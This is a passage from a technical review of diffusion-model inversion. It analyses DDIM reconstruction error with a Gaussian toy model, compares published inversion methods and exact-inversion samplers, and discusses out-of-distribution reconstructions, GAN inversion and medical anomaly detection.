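
The Gaussian pixel with standard deviation 0.5 shows the error in numbers. In the rescaled variable, the ideal noise predictor is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sigma\,\bar x}{0.25+\sigma^2}.$$

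At $\sigma=0.5$ the slope equals $\bar x$, so an inversion step to $\sigma=0.6$ multiplies the pixel by $1+0.1=1.1$. At $\sigma=0.6$ the slope is 0.984 times the new value, so the sampling step back multiplies it by $1-0.0984=0.9016$. Together, the two steps multiply the pixel by 0.992, a loss of 0.8%. With two half-size steps each way, the factor is 0.996 and the loss falls to 0.4%.

These factors do not depend on the pixel's value, so the relative error is the same for familiar and unfamiliar values. The absolute error grows with the distance from the mean. A deviation of 0.5 loses 0.004, and a deviation of 5 loses 0.04.

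With many pixels the factor differs between directions. If the training data have variance $\lambda$ along some principal component, one round-trip step loses a fraction of about

$$\frac{h^2\lambda}{(\lambda+\sigma^2)^2}$$

of the deviation along it, and a whole path of equal steps loses about $0.79\,h/\sqrt\lambda$ when $h$ is much smaller than $\sqrt\lambda$. Directions in which the training images barely vary therefore need much smaller steps. Take a single step from $\sigma=0$ to 0.01, roughly the lowest noise level in a common 1,000-level schedule. The round trip returns 99.96% of a deviation along a component with standard deviation 0.5, but only half of one along a component with standard deviation 0.01.

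A training image loses little from this because it hardly deviates in the narrow direction, but an unfamiliar image that deviates by 0.5 there loses 0.25. Even this linear model can therefore reconstruct unfamiliar images less accurately, although it recovers all of them as the step size approaches zero. Real noise predictors are also nonlinear, so a path's curvature depends on the image and could be higher or lower for a galaxy than for a dog.

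### Measured error against the number of steps

The full results of the original CIFAR-10 experiment, from 2020, show how the error falls between 10 and 1,000 steps:

| Steps | MSE (pixels 0 to 1) | PSNR | Root-mean-square error, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 18.5 dB | 30 |
| 20 | 0.0065 | 21.9 dB | 21 |
| 50 | 0.0023 | 26.4 dB | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 30.5 dB | 8 |
| 200 | 0.0004 | 34.0 dB | 5 |
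| 500 | 0.0001 | about 40 dB | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | about 40 dB | about 3 |

The error falls as the number of steps increases, except between the last two rows, where rounding to four decimals hides any difference. The first-order rule predicts that going from 10 to 100 steps should cut the MSE a hundredfold, but it fell only about sixteenfold. The rule describes the limit of small steps, and with 10 or 20 steps, each step is probably too large for it to apply.

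More recent tests use much larger latent diffusion models. Chen and colleagues measured an average PSNR of 31.2 dB for DDIM inversion on Stable Diffusion XL, using 50 steps, no text guidance and 4,498 photographs from the NOCAPS dataset. Zhang and colleagues measured 29.7 dB on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 2,298 photographs from COCO. Both correspond to errors of seven or eight brightness levels, including any error from the autoencoder. The SSIM scores were 0.777 and 0.621, far enough below 1 to indicate a considerable loss of local detail.

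### Unreliable inversion near zero noise

*SSI-DM* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger errors. It inverts 300 test images from LSUN Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs, with a model trained on bedrooms, and 300 ImageNet images with a model trained on ImageNet. Both models work directly on the pixels of 256×256 images. DDIM inversion and sampling each take 500 steps, using every second noise level out of 1,000. For the bedrooms, the paper also tests EDM, a diffusion model with a different parameterisation and noise schedule, using 200 Euler steps.

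Their own method, singularity skipping, changes only the start of the inversion. It adds a little Gaussian noise to the image, as in training, and begins at the corresponding low noise level.

| Model and images | Start of inversion | MSE | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, bedrooms | clean image | 0.177 | 0.606 | 0.289 |
| DDIM, bedrooms | level 39 of 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.879 |
| EDM, bedrooms | clean image | 0.025 | 0.365 | 0.639 |
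| EDM, bedrooms | $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.859 |
| DDIM, ImageNet | clean image | 0.072 | 0.398 | 0.541 |
| DDIM, ImageNet | level 3 of 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.967 |

The paper does not give the pixel scale for the MSE. An MSE of 0.177 is an error of about 107 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1 and about 54 if they run from −1 to 1. On either scale, the plain reconstructions of bedrooms are poor even though bedrooms should be familiar to the model, so the round trip can evidently fail for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar content. The CIFAR-10 result was 0.0001 at the same 500 steps, so the number of steps alone does not determine the accuracy.

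Min and colleagues attribute the failure to the low-dimensional structure of natural images. If the training images lie on a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, the score grows like $1/\sigma$ along sampling paths as the noise approaches zero. Paths from many different codes then converge on almost the same picture. Inversion from the clean picture has to select one of these paths where the network's relative errors are largest. As evidence, they found nearly orthogonal codes that produced visually similar reconstructions. Adding noise to the picture selects a path at random and starts inversion at a higher noise level, where the network's predictions are more reliable.

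A second experiment, on 100 bedroom images with EDM, varied the number of steps. When inversion started from the clean image, the MSE was 0.028 with 40 steps, 0.021 with 100 and 0.023 with 200. When it started at $\sigma=0.1$, the MSE fell from 0.024 to 0.012 and then 0.008. Extra steps therefore helped little unless the inversion skipped the lowest noise levels. However, a very small skip at 100 steps raised the MSE from 0.021 to 0.026, although it improved LPIPS and SSIM.

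These gains may not carry over to out-of-distribution images. Sampling has to remove the added noise again, and what it removes depends on what the training images look like. In the Gaussian model, exact sampling from ratio $\sigma$ down to zero multiplies both the image's deviation and the added noise by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}} .$$

Level 39 in their schedule corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.14, so the factor is 0.07 along a component with standard deviation 0.01. This removes almost all of the added noise, but it also shrinks an unfamiliar deviation of 0.5 to 0.036. The exact flow from the clean image would have returned the full deviation. Skipping thus makes the round trip more stable by making it depend on the training data.

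The error bound that Min and colleagues prove for their method is consistent with this. It assumes that the score stays below $C/\sigma$ for some constant $C$. Their own analysis gives a score of about $r/\sigma^2$ for a fixed point at distance $r$ from the training surface, so the assumption fails there once $\sigma$ is small enough. They report reconstruction results only for the kind of images each model was trained on.

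### Classifier-free guidance

Text-to-image systems usually strengthen the influence of the prompt by running the noise predictor twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and extrapolating:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{empty}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}}).$$

This is classifier-free guidance, and $w$ is the guidance scale. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, while image generation often uses values around 7.5.

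If inversion and sampling use the same large scale, any change in the difference between the two predictions enters the residue multiplied by $w$. The path can become more strongly curved, but smaller steps still reduce the error. The outcome is worse when a user inverts at scale 1 and samples at a higher scale. Each step then leaves an additional mismatch of

$$h\,(w-1)\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}}).$$

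The two directions solve different equations, so the mismatch at each step is first order in $h$. Over the whole path, these mismatches add up to an amount that does not shrink with more steps.

Published editing results indicate the damage only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues reproduce earlier scores for how well the editing method Prompt-to-Prompt preserves the parts of a picture that should not change. With plain DDIM inversion, the PSNR of these parts was 17.9 dB. Null-text inversion raised it to 27.0 dB by adjusting the input for the empty prompt until the sampling path follows the stored inversion path. These scores also reflect discretisation error and the edit itself, so they do not isolate the effect of guidance. Null-text inversion also relies on stored information about the path for its improvement, much as edit-friendly inversion does.

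The simplest precaution in a reconstruction experiment is to switch guidance off, as Chen and colleagues did by setting the scale to 1 in both directions. Wang, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion*, go further by also measuring reconstruction without any prompt. A well-chosen prompt can hide drift along the path, and a badly matched one can make an accurate inversion look poor.

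### Instability in high dimension

Small errors in a noise code matter more where the sampler stretches distances. Wang and colleagues restate a theorem according to which such stretching is almost inevitable for large images. Let $F$ be the exact map from codes to images, $J_F(z)$ the matrix of its derivatives at the code $z$, and $u_1,\dots,u_n$ perpendicular directions of unit length. The instability coefficient is the geometric mean of the stretching along them:

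$$\bar{\mathcal E}_F(z)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^n \lVert J_F(z)\,u_i\rVert\right)^{1/n}.$$

The theorem gives a lower bound on the share of real images for which this coefficient exceeds a chosen $M>1$. The bound counts all real images except those that the model generates with a density above a certain threshold and those whose codes have a squared norm above $2n+3\sqrt{2n}$.

This is because the density of generated images at $F(z)$ equals the Gaussian density at $z$ divided by the factor by which $F$ expands volume there. If the norm of the code $z$ is not too large, its Gaussian density cannot be extremely small. So if the density at the image is extremely low, $F$ must expand volume by a large factor at $z$, and the average stretching must be large too.

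Wang and colleagues write that both exceptional groups vanish as the dimension $n$ grows, but high dimension alone cannot be enough. If every pixel is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, the exact sampler halves every distance in any number of dimensions, so the coefficient is always 0.5. The conclusion also requires real images to have very low density under the model, and the paper does attribute the instability to a sparse generated distribution.

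An out-of-distribution image has low density almost by definition, but it may still avoid the instability. The pixel ten standard deviations from the mean has low density because its code is very improbable, which requires no stretching. In the theorem, such images belong to the group with overlong codes.

*Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) estimates the stretching by finite differences in a two-dimensional model of three Gaussian clusters, then inverts and regenerates data and examines the correlation between each sample's reconstruction error and its coefficient. This addresses why some round trips are inaccurate, but a correlation with stretching does not by itself connect the error to unfamiliar content. Inversion also reverses the stretching, so an error it makes near the clean image shrinks before sampling stretches it again. Only errors made near the noise end are fully magnified.

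### The autoencoder limit

A latent diffusion model returns $\mathcal D(\hat z_0)$, where $\hat z_0$ is the latent array after the round trip and $z_0=\mathcal E(x)$ is the original one. The total error satisfies

$$\lVert x-\mathcal D(\hat z_0)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert x-\mathcal D(z_0)\rVert+\lVert \mathcal D(z_0)-\mathcal D(\hat z_0)\rVert .$$

A better sampler can reduce the second term to zero, but the first remains because the encoder discards detail before inversion begins. Stable Diffusion v1 compresses images by a factor of 48, so its decoder can produce only a small subset of all possible images exactly. Photographs compress well because neighbouring pixels are closely related. White noise, which a later section discusses, is the hardest case because it lacks this redundancy.

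Searching for a latent array that decodes to a closer match can sometimes improve on the encoder's output, but it cannot exactly reproduce an image outside the decoder's range. This search is part of the autoencoder stage and does not involve diffusion.

An experiment can separate the two errors by reporting the score of $\mathcal D(\mathcal E(x))$ next to that of the full round trip. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the same autoencoder for every method within each table, so differences between rows reflect the inversion methods. Their tables omit the autoencoder-only score, which would show how much room for improvement is left. Min and colleagues list the effects of the autoencoder and of guidance on inversion as open theoretical questions.

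### Solving each inversion step

DDIM inversion substitutes the previous array once for the unknown $x_t$. Fixed-point iteration repeats the substitution. In the rescaled variables, with $\bar y_k$ the current guess for $\bar x_t$ and $y_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\bar y_k$ the same guess on the network's input scale, it computes

$$\bar y_{k+1}=\bar x_{t-1}+h\,\epsilon_\theta(y_k,t)$$

until the guess stops changing. The sampling step then subtracts exactly what inversion added, and the residue disappears.

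In the Gaussian example, the step from 0.5 to 0.6 returns 0.9903 of the pixel after one substitution, 0.9990 after two and 0.9999 after three. Each substitution reduces the error about tenfold, because $h$ times the slope of the prediction is 0.098. Repeated substitutions are certain to converge if this product is below 1 in every direction. If it is larger, they can overshoot and diverge, so the repair can fail when the network's prediction has a steep slope.

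AIDI (accelerated iterative diffusion inversion), from 2023, uses this iteration and speeds it up by averaging successive noise predictions. ReNoise, from 2024, likewise repeats each inversion step and refines the predicted noise. Chen and colleagues compared both with DDIM inversion on Stable Diffusion XL and the NOCAPS photographs, reimplementing AIDI for the purpose:

| Method | Network evaluations during inversion | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
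|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 50 | 31.2 dB | 0.777 | 0.314 |
| ReNoise | 150 | 33.1 dB | 0.786 | 0.241 |
| AIDI | 150 | 33.2 dB | 0.837 | 0.221 |
| Iteration-free estimator | 50 | 33.5 dB | 0.849 | 0.205 |

The gain of about 2 dB reduces the error from seven brightness levels to between five and six. More iterations do not always help. With one to four extra iterations per step, plain fixed-point iteration scored 33.06, 33.44, 33.66 and 33.61 dB, and the best number of iterations varied from image to image.

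The last row of the table is their own method. During inversion the clean latent array is known, so they can calculate the error in the network's estimate of it at the previous step. They assume that this error stays about the same at the next step and use it to predict $x_t$ directly. Assuming no error lowered the PSNR to 31.8 dB. The method thus works even when the network is inaccurate, as long as its error changes slowly between steps. A good DDIM round trip requires the same consistency.

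The iterative methods did less well on the older Stable Diffusion v1.4. Zhang and colleagues measured 31.0 dB for ReNoise, 29.7 dB for plain DDIM inversion and 29.1 dB for their version of AIDI. The comparison was uneven because AIDI ran with its recommended 20 steps and the others with 50. They also found that ReNoise could return a completely black image for pictures with large white areas, on which DDIM and AIDI performed poorly too. Their own method, EasyInv, averages each array with the previous one during part of the inversion, and it scored 30.2 dB. On Stable Diffusion XL, Chen and colleagues found that EasyInv scored 28.5 dB, worse than plain DDIM by PSNR.

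DPM-solvers are faster samplers, and their higher-order versions combine predictions from several points to follow a curved path in fewer steps. Inverting them raises a similar problem with more unknowns. A 2024 method by Hong and colleagues solves the resulting equations numerically, by gradient descent or repeated correction, so its inversion is exact only to the extent that these iterations converge.

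### Samplers with an algebraic inverse

Another group of methods changes the sampler so that every step can be undone without a search. EDICT, short for exact diffusion inversion via coupled transformations, carries two copies of the array, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, and updates them alternately. Leaving out a small averaging step that keeps the copies together, sampling computes

$$\bar a'=\bar a-h\,\epsilon_\theta(b),\qquad \bar b'=\bar b-h\,\epsilon_\theta(a').$$

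To reverse the step, one evaluates the network at $a'$ to recover $\bar b$, then at $b$ to recover $\bar a$. Glow's layers use the same technique.

BDIA (bidirectional integration approximation) and BELM (bidirectional explicit linear multi-step) use neighbouring points on the path in place of a second copy. The simplest rule of this type is

$$\bar x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t+1}-(\sigma_{t+1}-\sigma_{t-1})\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

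The network's only input is the middle array, which is known in both directions, so rearranging the equation inverts the step. Exact reconstruction then requires two arrays at the noise end, just as EDICT requires both its copies.

Wu and colleagues state that, for a fixed noise predictor, BELM's inversion and sampling maps are exact inverses. They describe DDIM's reconstruction error as a structural defect that more data would not fix. However, the update rule they print combines predictions at the current array and the previous one. Inverting that rule directly would require recovering an array from its predicted noise. The simple rule above does not require this.

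The algebra works regardless of how good the network's predictions are so, as with Glow, we can't infer anything about what the network has learned from near-perfect reconstructions. In a latent model, the autoencoder still introduces reconstruction error.

### Exploding inverses

Rounding error becomes harmful when the inverse magnifies it. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed that common invertible architectures can become impossible to invert in practice. They report failures on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and some normalizing flows could not generate samples.

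Inverting one of Glow's layers, $w'=s\,w+m$, can lose accuracy because it requires dividing by $s$. Suppose an unfamiliar input leads the network to output $s=10^{-6}$ and $m=3$. Near 3, single-precision numbers are about $2.4\times10^{-7}$ apart, so storing $w'$ can introduce an error of $1.2\times10^{-7}$. Dividing by $s$ turns this into an error of 0.12 in $w$. Rounding $w'$ therefore loses most of the information about $w$, even though the layer is invertible in exact arithmetic.

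Training discourages such values only for inputs that resemble the training data. For uses that require invertibility everywhere, such as applying a flow to out-of-distribution images, Behrmann and colleagues recommend building blocks that are stable by design. When a network only has to be invertible near the data it processes, they propose adding a penalty during training.

Their work concerns invertible networks, but exactly invertible diffusion samplers can magnify rounding errors too. Under the two-step rule above, an error can change sign at every step. For the Gaussian pixel, sampling from $\sigma=14.1$ shrinks the rescaled value about 28-fold, and with small steps the alternating error grows by about the same factor. Along a component with standard deviation 0.01, the factor is about 1,400. Half-precision arithmetic, which Zhang and colleagues used by default for speed, rounds to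 roughly one part in 2,000, so growth on this scale could ruin a reconstruction that would be exact without rounding.

Any sampler that follows the exact flow has a similar limit on its accuracy. By the earlier bound, the flow magnifies errors by at most a factor of $28^K$. At $K=3$, this keeps single-precision rounding errors to about 0.001. At $K=5$, the factor is about 17 million, which would allow rounding errors as large as the picture's contrast.

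## Reconstructions of unseen object classes and domains

Most measurements in the previous section used images similar to the model's training data. Testing premise 3, that accuracy depends little on familiarity, requires a model with a narrow training set to invert and reconstruct images of another kind. In their dog-face experiment, Zhu and colleagues do this for five unfamiliar domains and also measure the error on dogs.

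### A dog-face model on faces, buildings and galaxies

The model works directly on pixels and takes no text prompt, so neither an autoencoder nor guidance affects the errors. The test images differ from dog faces to varying degrees. Celebrity portraits also show a centred face, while churches and bedrooms have little in common with the dog images except that they are photographs. The galaxies are telescope images, and the radiation fields come from simulations of interstellar dust, with emission at wavelengths of 4.5, 24 and 250 micrometres shown as blue, green and red.

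The mean absolute error hardly follows this order. Errors for the unfamiliar domains range from 8% lower than for dogs (galaxies) to 5% higher (radiation fields). The reported uncertainties are between 0.0006 and 0.001, so these two differences are probably real, though small. Galaxy images may have a low error because they are mostly dark sky, with little detail to lose.

Zhu and colleagues do not give the number of steps for these reconstructions. They used 60 DDIM steps in total in their generation experiments. If they used as few here, the step-size error could be large for every kind of image and could hide smaller differences between domains.

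A comparison with another model supports this suspicion. *DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021) reconstructed celebrity portraits with a pixel-space model trained on the same collection, and measured mean absolute errors of 0.020 to 0.024. Both papers list identical scores for several GAN inversion methods, which suggests they use the same pixel scale. If so, even on dogs, the dog model's error is three to four times the portrait model's error on portraits.

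At test time, Kim and colleagues used 200 steps to invert each image and 40 to reconstruct it, and they stopped the inversion between levels 300 and 600 of 1,000. Their results therefore show that the dog model reconstructs unfamiliar images only slightly worse than familiar ones when the overall error is fairly large. It remains unknown whether the errors for dogs and galaxies would still match at 1,000 steps, when the shared error should be much smaller.

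### Faces from another collection, and a horse

Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, tested a much smaller shift. They trained pixel-space models on FFHQ and reconstructed 30,000 images from CelebA-HQ at 128×128 pixels. Both datasets contain portrait photographs of people, so the test images are only slightly out-of-distribution.

Their baseline, an ordinary DDIM model, had an MSE of 0.019 with 10 steps, 0.008 with 20, 0.003 with 50 and 0.002 with 100. These errors are similar in size to the in-distribution errors of the original CIFAR-10 experiment and fall in a similar way as steps increase, although the networks and image sizes differ.

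The diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder network that summarises the picture in 512 numbers, called the semantic code. The noise predictor takes this code as an extra input during both inversion and sampling. With 100 steps, the MSE fell to 0.00006, which corresponds to an error of about two brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. This is near-perfect by most standards. The paper does not report the error on FFHQ portraits, so the effect of switching collections on the error is unknown for both models.

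The improvement follows from the step-size analysis in the previous section. Suppose the semantic code told the noise predictor the clean image $x_0$ exactly. The prediction would then be

$$\epsilon=\frac{\bar x-x_0}{\sigma}.$$

Its solutions are straight lines, $\bar x=x_0+\sigma c$, along which the prediction is a constant array $c$, so the round trip is exact at any step size. A semantic code that captures only part of the image can still straighten the path. In the experiment, 20 steps with the semantic code gave an SSIM of 0.927, compared with 0.917 for 100 steps without it.

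Giving the model information about the image can therefore make inversion and reconstruction more accurate at a given number of steps. This advantage should shrink when the encoder describes an image badly, but the measurements on faces do not test that. Preechakul and colleagues passed one photograph of a horse through the face model. They show the reconstruction and describe it as very close to the original, but give no error value.

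They credit such results to the noise code, which for a 128×128 colour image holds 49,152 numbers, as many as the image. Replacing the noise code with random noise while keeping the semantic code raised the MSE on the portraits from 0.00006 to 0.007. The output kept the overall appearance of the face but changed details such as hair and skin.

### Why translation between unseen domains is not a round trip

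Kim and colleagues also turn portrait paintings and animation stills into other styles that the model has not seen, such as Pixar characters or Neanderthals. This might look like further evidence that a face model can reconstruct unfamiliar images, but the source image does not survive the first stage:

1. Add random noise to the source image, usually up to level 500 of 1,000.
2. Sample deterministically from the noisy array with the original model.
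3. Repeat both steps until the result resembles the training images.
4. Invert this new image and sample from its code with a second version of the model. This version has been fine-tuned with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to produce the target style.

With a common linear noise schedule, noising an image to level 500 reduces its contrast to about 28% of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. Coarse structure survives, and the model replaces the rest with details learned from the faces in its training data.

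The sampling in step 2 is deterministic, yet the image still moves into the trained domain. To preserve an unfamiliar picture, a deterministic sampler must also start from an array produced by inversion, which encodes the picture's details in that array, whereas random noise destroys them.

The table lists the diffusion results with error values. All the models work on pixels without text guidance. Mean absolute errors (MAE) cannot be compared with mean squared errors.

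| Source and model | Training images | Test images | Steps | Measure | In-distribution error | Out-of-distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | dog faces | human faces | not stated | MAE | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| same model | dog faces | churches | not stated | MAE | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| same model | dog faces | bedrooms | not stated | MAE | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| same model | dog faces | galaxies | not stated | MAE | 0.073 | 0.067 |
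| same model | dog faces | radiation fields | not stated | MAE | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| Preechakul and colleagues, plain DDIM | FFHQ faces | CelebA-HQ faces | 100 | MSE | not reported | 0.002 |
| Preechakul and colleagues, with semantic code | FFHQ faces | CelebA-HQ faces | 100 | MSE | not reported | 0.00006 |
| Kim and colleagues | CelebA-HQ faces | CelebA-HQ faces | 200 up, 40 down | MAE | 0.020–0.024 | not reported |

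### Flow-matching models

*UniEdit-Flow* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers related evidence from flow-matching models, though not from the same test. It proposes an inversion method that predicts each step and then corrects it, and reports that cluttered scenes are hard to invert and cause various methods to fail. Clutter is common in ordinary photographs, so this difficulty may have more to do with how much detail a picture contains than with how unfamiliar it is.

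*What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?* (2026) uses a flow-matching model trained on cat faces to restore low-resolution or partly masked pictures of dogs and wild animals. On 50 images per domain, its method's LPIPS error for increasing resolution was 0.183 for dogs and 0.195 for wild animals, compared with 0.260 and 0.309 for a competing method, FLOWER. The paper attributes FLOWER's larger errors to guidance that relies too strongly on what the cat model has learned.

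Restoring a low-resolution image depends on the model's training because the model has to supply fine detail that the image no longer contains. A model trained on cats may supply the wrong kind of detail for other subjects. Inverting an image and then reconstructing it need not depend on training in this way, because the noise code can carry all the detail.

### The claim that a frozen model can represent unseen domains

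From these reconstructions, Zhu and colleagues conclude that a trained diffusion model is a good approximation of a mapping between noisy arrays and images, and that deterministic sampling is the right tool for using it. In their view, the two together can represent arbitrary images without any change to the weights, so creating pictures of a new domain would only require finding the right codes.

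They contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning. After about 30 minutes of further training on 1,000 images from a new domain, the models still generated images of their original domain. If codes can produce images of a new domain when this fine-tuning could not, the frozen network seems to have an unused ability to depict things absent from its training data.

Invertibility alone explains much of the evidence. An exact flow maps every image to a code and back to the same image, even if the network always predicts zero noise. The similar errors for dogs and galaxies also fit this explanation, since one would expect lower errors for dogs if reconstruction depended mainly on what the model had learned about them.

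The drift towards a dog when the sampler adds randomness also fits this explanation. Fresh noise gradually overwrites the details stored in the code, and the network fills the gaps with what it learned in training. Kim and colleagues use the same effect deliberately to turn a painting into a photographic face.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the codes of unfamiliar images follow a Gaussian distribution regardless of the network's parameters. Their proof concerns the random noising formula used in training, so it does not apply to codes from DDIM inversion. The statistics of those codes are an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

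### New images from nearby codes

Generating images that nobody has inverted would be stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues attempt this with the following procedure:

1. Invert 1,000 images of the new domain. They recommend stopping at about level 800 of 1,000, before the noise end.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of the resulting arrays, and draw a random array from a Gaussian with these values.
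3. Mix this random array with one of the inverted arrays by moving along an arc between them, which keeps the length of the mixture typical.
4. Discard the mixture if its distances and angles to other inverted arrays are unusual. This removes about 84% of candidates.
5. Sample deterministically from the remaining arrays with the frozen model.

They judge the results by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of two image collections using features from a classification network; lower scores are better. Their scores were 62.9 for bedrooms, 64.5 for human faces, 64.8 for churches and 78.2 for dogs. Each score is an average over four models trained on different domains, which would include the one trained on the domain being tested. Asyrp, a method that learns to edit existing images using a text-matching loss, scored between 58.7 and 66.4 and did slightly worse than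 theirs only on bedrooms.

These images are far from normal output. The plain DDIM models of Preechakul and colleagues had FID scores between 5.8 and 12.0 when generating images from their own training domains in 100 steps. The comparison is rough because those images were smaller and the scores used 50,000 samples instead of 5,000, and using more samples tends to lower FID.

Specialists rated the astrophysical images from 1 to 5. Galaxies averaged 2.88, a clear improvement over Asyrp's 1.84. Radiation fields averaged 1.52, compared with 1.35 for Asyrp, and so remained close to the bottom of the scale.

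Invertibility does not guarantee even this much, though because the flow is continuous, a small enough change to a church's code will produce a picture close to that church. The new images are therefore evidence of more than continuity only if they differ substantially from the 1,000 references. FID cannot establish this, because slightly altered copies of the references could also score well. Zhu and colleagues address the concern by showing references and samples side by side, and they find less variety when the new domain is close to the training domain. Measuring the distance from each sample to its nearest reference image would be a more direct check.

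The earlier Gaussian model shows what mixing codes can achieve without any understanding of churches. Sampling in that model is linear apart from a constant shift, so mixing two codes mixes their pictures in the same proportions. Halfway between two perpendicular codes of equal length, each has a weight of 0.71, so the reference church would still be visible at 71% of its contrast, with another picture laid over it. Producing a coherent new church would take more than this linear blending.

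Two other findings suggest that much of the information about the new domain comes from the inverted images. Random arrays drawn from the fitted Gaussian gave poor results, and even after filtering by distance and angle, they tended to produce images from the trained domain. Successful samples had to start from the array of an actual image.

The method also works better when the new domain is further from the training data. With a dog model, less randomness can be added when reconstructing cats than when reconstructing churches, because the cats turn into dogs more easily. This suggests that the main difficulty is keeping codes away from those that produce dogs. If general visual knowledge from the training data were the main help, one might expect cats to be easier to reconstruct than churches.

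Preechakul and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, noting that good reconstruction "may not necessarily be an indicator of good representation learning". They warn that the codes for out-of-distribution images may no longer allow interpretation or interpolation, even though the reconstructions are good.

Plain DDIM codes interpolate poorly even within the trained domain. When Preechakul and colleagues mixed the codes of two face photographs, the intermediate images shared the composition and background colours but did not look like either person. Poor interpolation is therefore not specific to unfamiliar images, but it shows that a code can contain everything needed to restore an image without organising its content usefully.

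### Generators without an invertible map

A GAN can produce similar-looking results without invertibility. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) used a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ faces to reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. StyleGAN normally feeds a single vector of 512 numbers into all 18 of its layers. Searching for such a vector did not give reasonable reproductions, so they allowed a different vector for each layer, 9,216 numbers in all. For each picture, gradient descent adjusted these numbers to reduce a loss combining pixel error with differences in an image classifier's activations.

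| Kind of picture | Loss (in the paper's units) | Loss relative to faces | Distance of the code from that of the average face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.309 | 1 | 31 |
| Cats | 0.740 | 2.4 | 71 |
| Dogs | 0.845 | 2.7 | 75 |
| Cars | 1.269 | 4.1 | 83 |
| Paintings | 3.451 | 11.2 | 105 |

Each row gives the better result from two starting points for the search. The cats, dogs and cars are recognisable and of fairly high quality, but the face generator clearly reproduces faces best, whereas the dog diffusion model has no such clear advantage on dogs. The paintings share the overall structure of a face but have a much larger loss than the cars, so resemblance to a face does not fully explain the order. With only 25 pictures, individual images may affect the averages considerably.

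Even the position of a face matters. Shifting a face 140 pixels to the right gave a loss of 0.782, slightly above the average for cats. Preechakul and colleagues also shifted a face sideways, and their diffusion autoencoder still reconstructed it closely, though they again give no error value.

A StyleGAN image has 1,024×1,024 pixels and three colour channels, which is about 340 times as many numbers as the enlarged code contains. A smooth map from so few numbers can cover only a tiny part of the space of images, so no theorem guarantees that some code will reproduce a given image of a cat. In this respect, we learn more about the network when a face generator reproduces a cat than when a diffusion model completes a round trip. Abdal and colleagues take such reproductions as a sign that the filters learned from faces are general.

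Reconstruction error depends on the size of the latent code as well as on the training. When Preechakul and colleagues inverted CelebA-HQ portraits with StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator, the MSE was 0.016 with a code of 512 numbers and 0.006 with a code of 7,168.

When Abdal and colleagues mixed the codes of two faces, they obtained smooth transitions, but mixing failed with pairs of other pictures, and the outlines of human faces appeared halfway between pictures of different kinds. They suspect that the early layers still build a face and that the later layers paint over it. To find out how much the trained weights contribute, they repeated the search in a network with random weights. They present the results only as pictures, so, as with the untrained diffusion network described earlier, there is no measurement of how much training contributes.

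Other decoders make more visible errors on images unlike their training data. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) uses a decoder trained on ImageNet to turn the features of DINOv2, an image-recognition network, back into pictures. On synthetic frames from a robot-control task, the decoder preserved the layout but shifted the colours, which the paper attributes to the difference between these frames and natural photographs. GAN inversion methods that use a trained encoder have similar trouble with unusual details. Kim and colleagues show that two of these methods fail to reproduce a hand resting on a cheek, a rare pose in the training portraits, while their own diffusion model preserves it.

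## Reconstructions of medical scans

Published work on diffusion models and medical scans covers three situations that are easy to run together:

- **Scan-trained models given similar scans.** Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, trained a diffusion autoencoder from scratch on CheXpert, a collection of about 200,000 chest X-rays, and then edited X-rays from the same collection. These images are in-distribution.
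- **Healthy-only models given diseased scans.** Most of the picture is familiar, but the lesion (the area of diseased tissue) is not.
- **Photograph-trained models given scans.** The whole picture is unfamiliar.

Only healthy-only and photograph-trained models can provide evidence about out-of-distribution reconstruction.

### Why anomaly detection needs the lesion to disappear

Researchers train models on healthy scans mainly to find disease without outlining lesions by hand. The model turns a patient's scan $x$ into a "pseudo-healthy" version $\hat x$, and the difference $|x-\hat x|$ at each pixel gives an anomaly map. *CADD* (2025) does this for brain scans with a diffusion model.

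The method works only if the model replaces the lesion with healthy tissue and leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. An exact reconstruction includes the lesion too, so the difference map is zero everywhere and detection fails.

Most diffusion methods therefore destroy part of the image on purpose. According to *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of the field, they usually add random noise up to an intermediate level and then denoise. The Gaussian model shows the difficulty. As with singularity skipping, only a fraction $\sqrt{\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)}$ of a deviation survives random noising and exact sampling. With a common linear noise schedule, $\sigma$ is about 0.34 at level 100 and 3.4 at level 500:

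| Way to the noisy array | Coarse anatomy (standard deviation 10) | Fine anatomy (0.5) | Lesion-like pattern (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, level 100 | over 99% | 83% | 28% |
| Random noise, level 500 | 95% | 14% | 3% |
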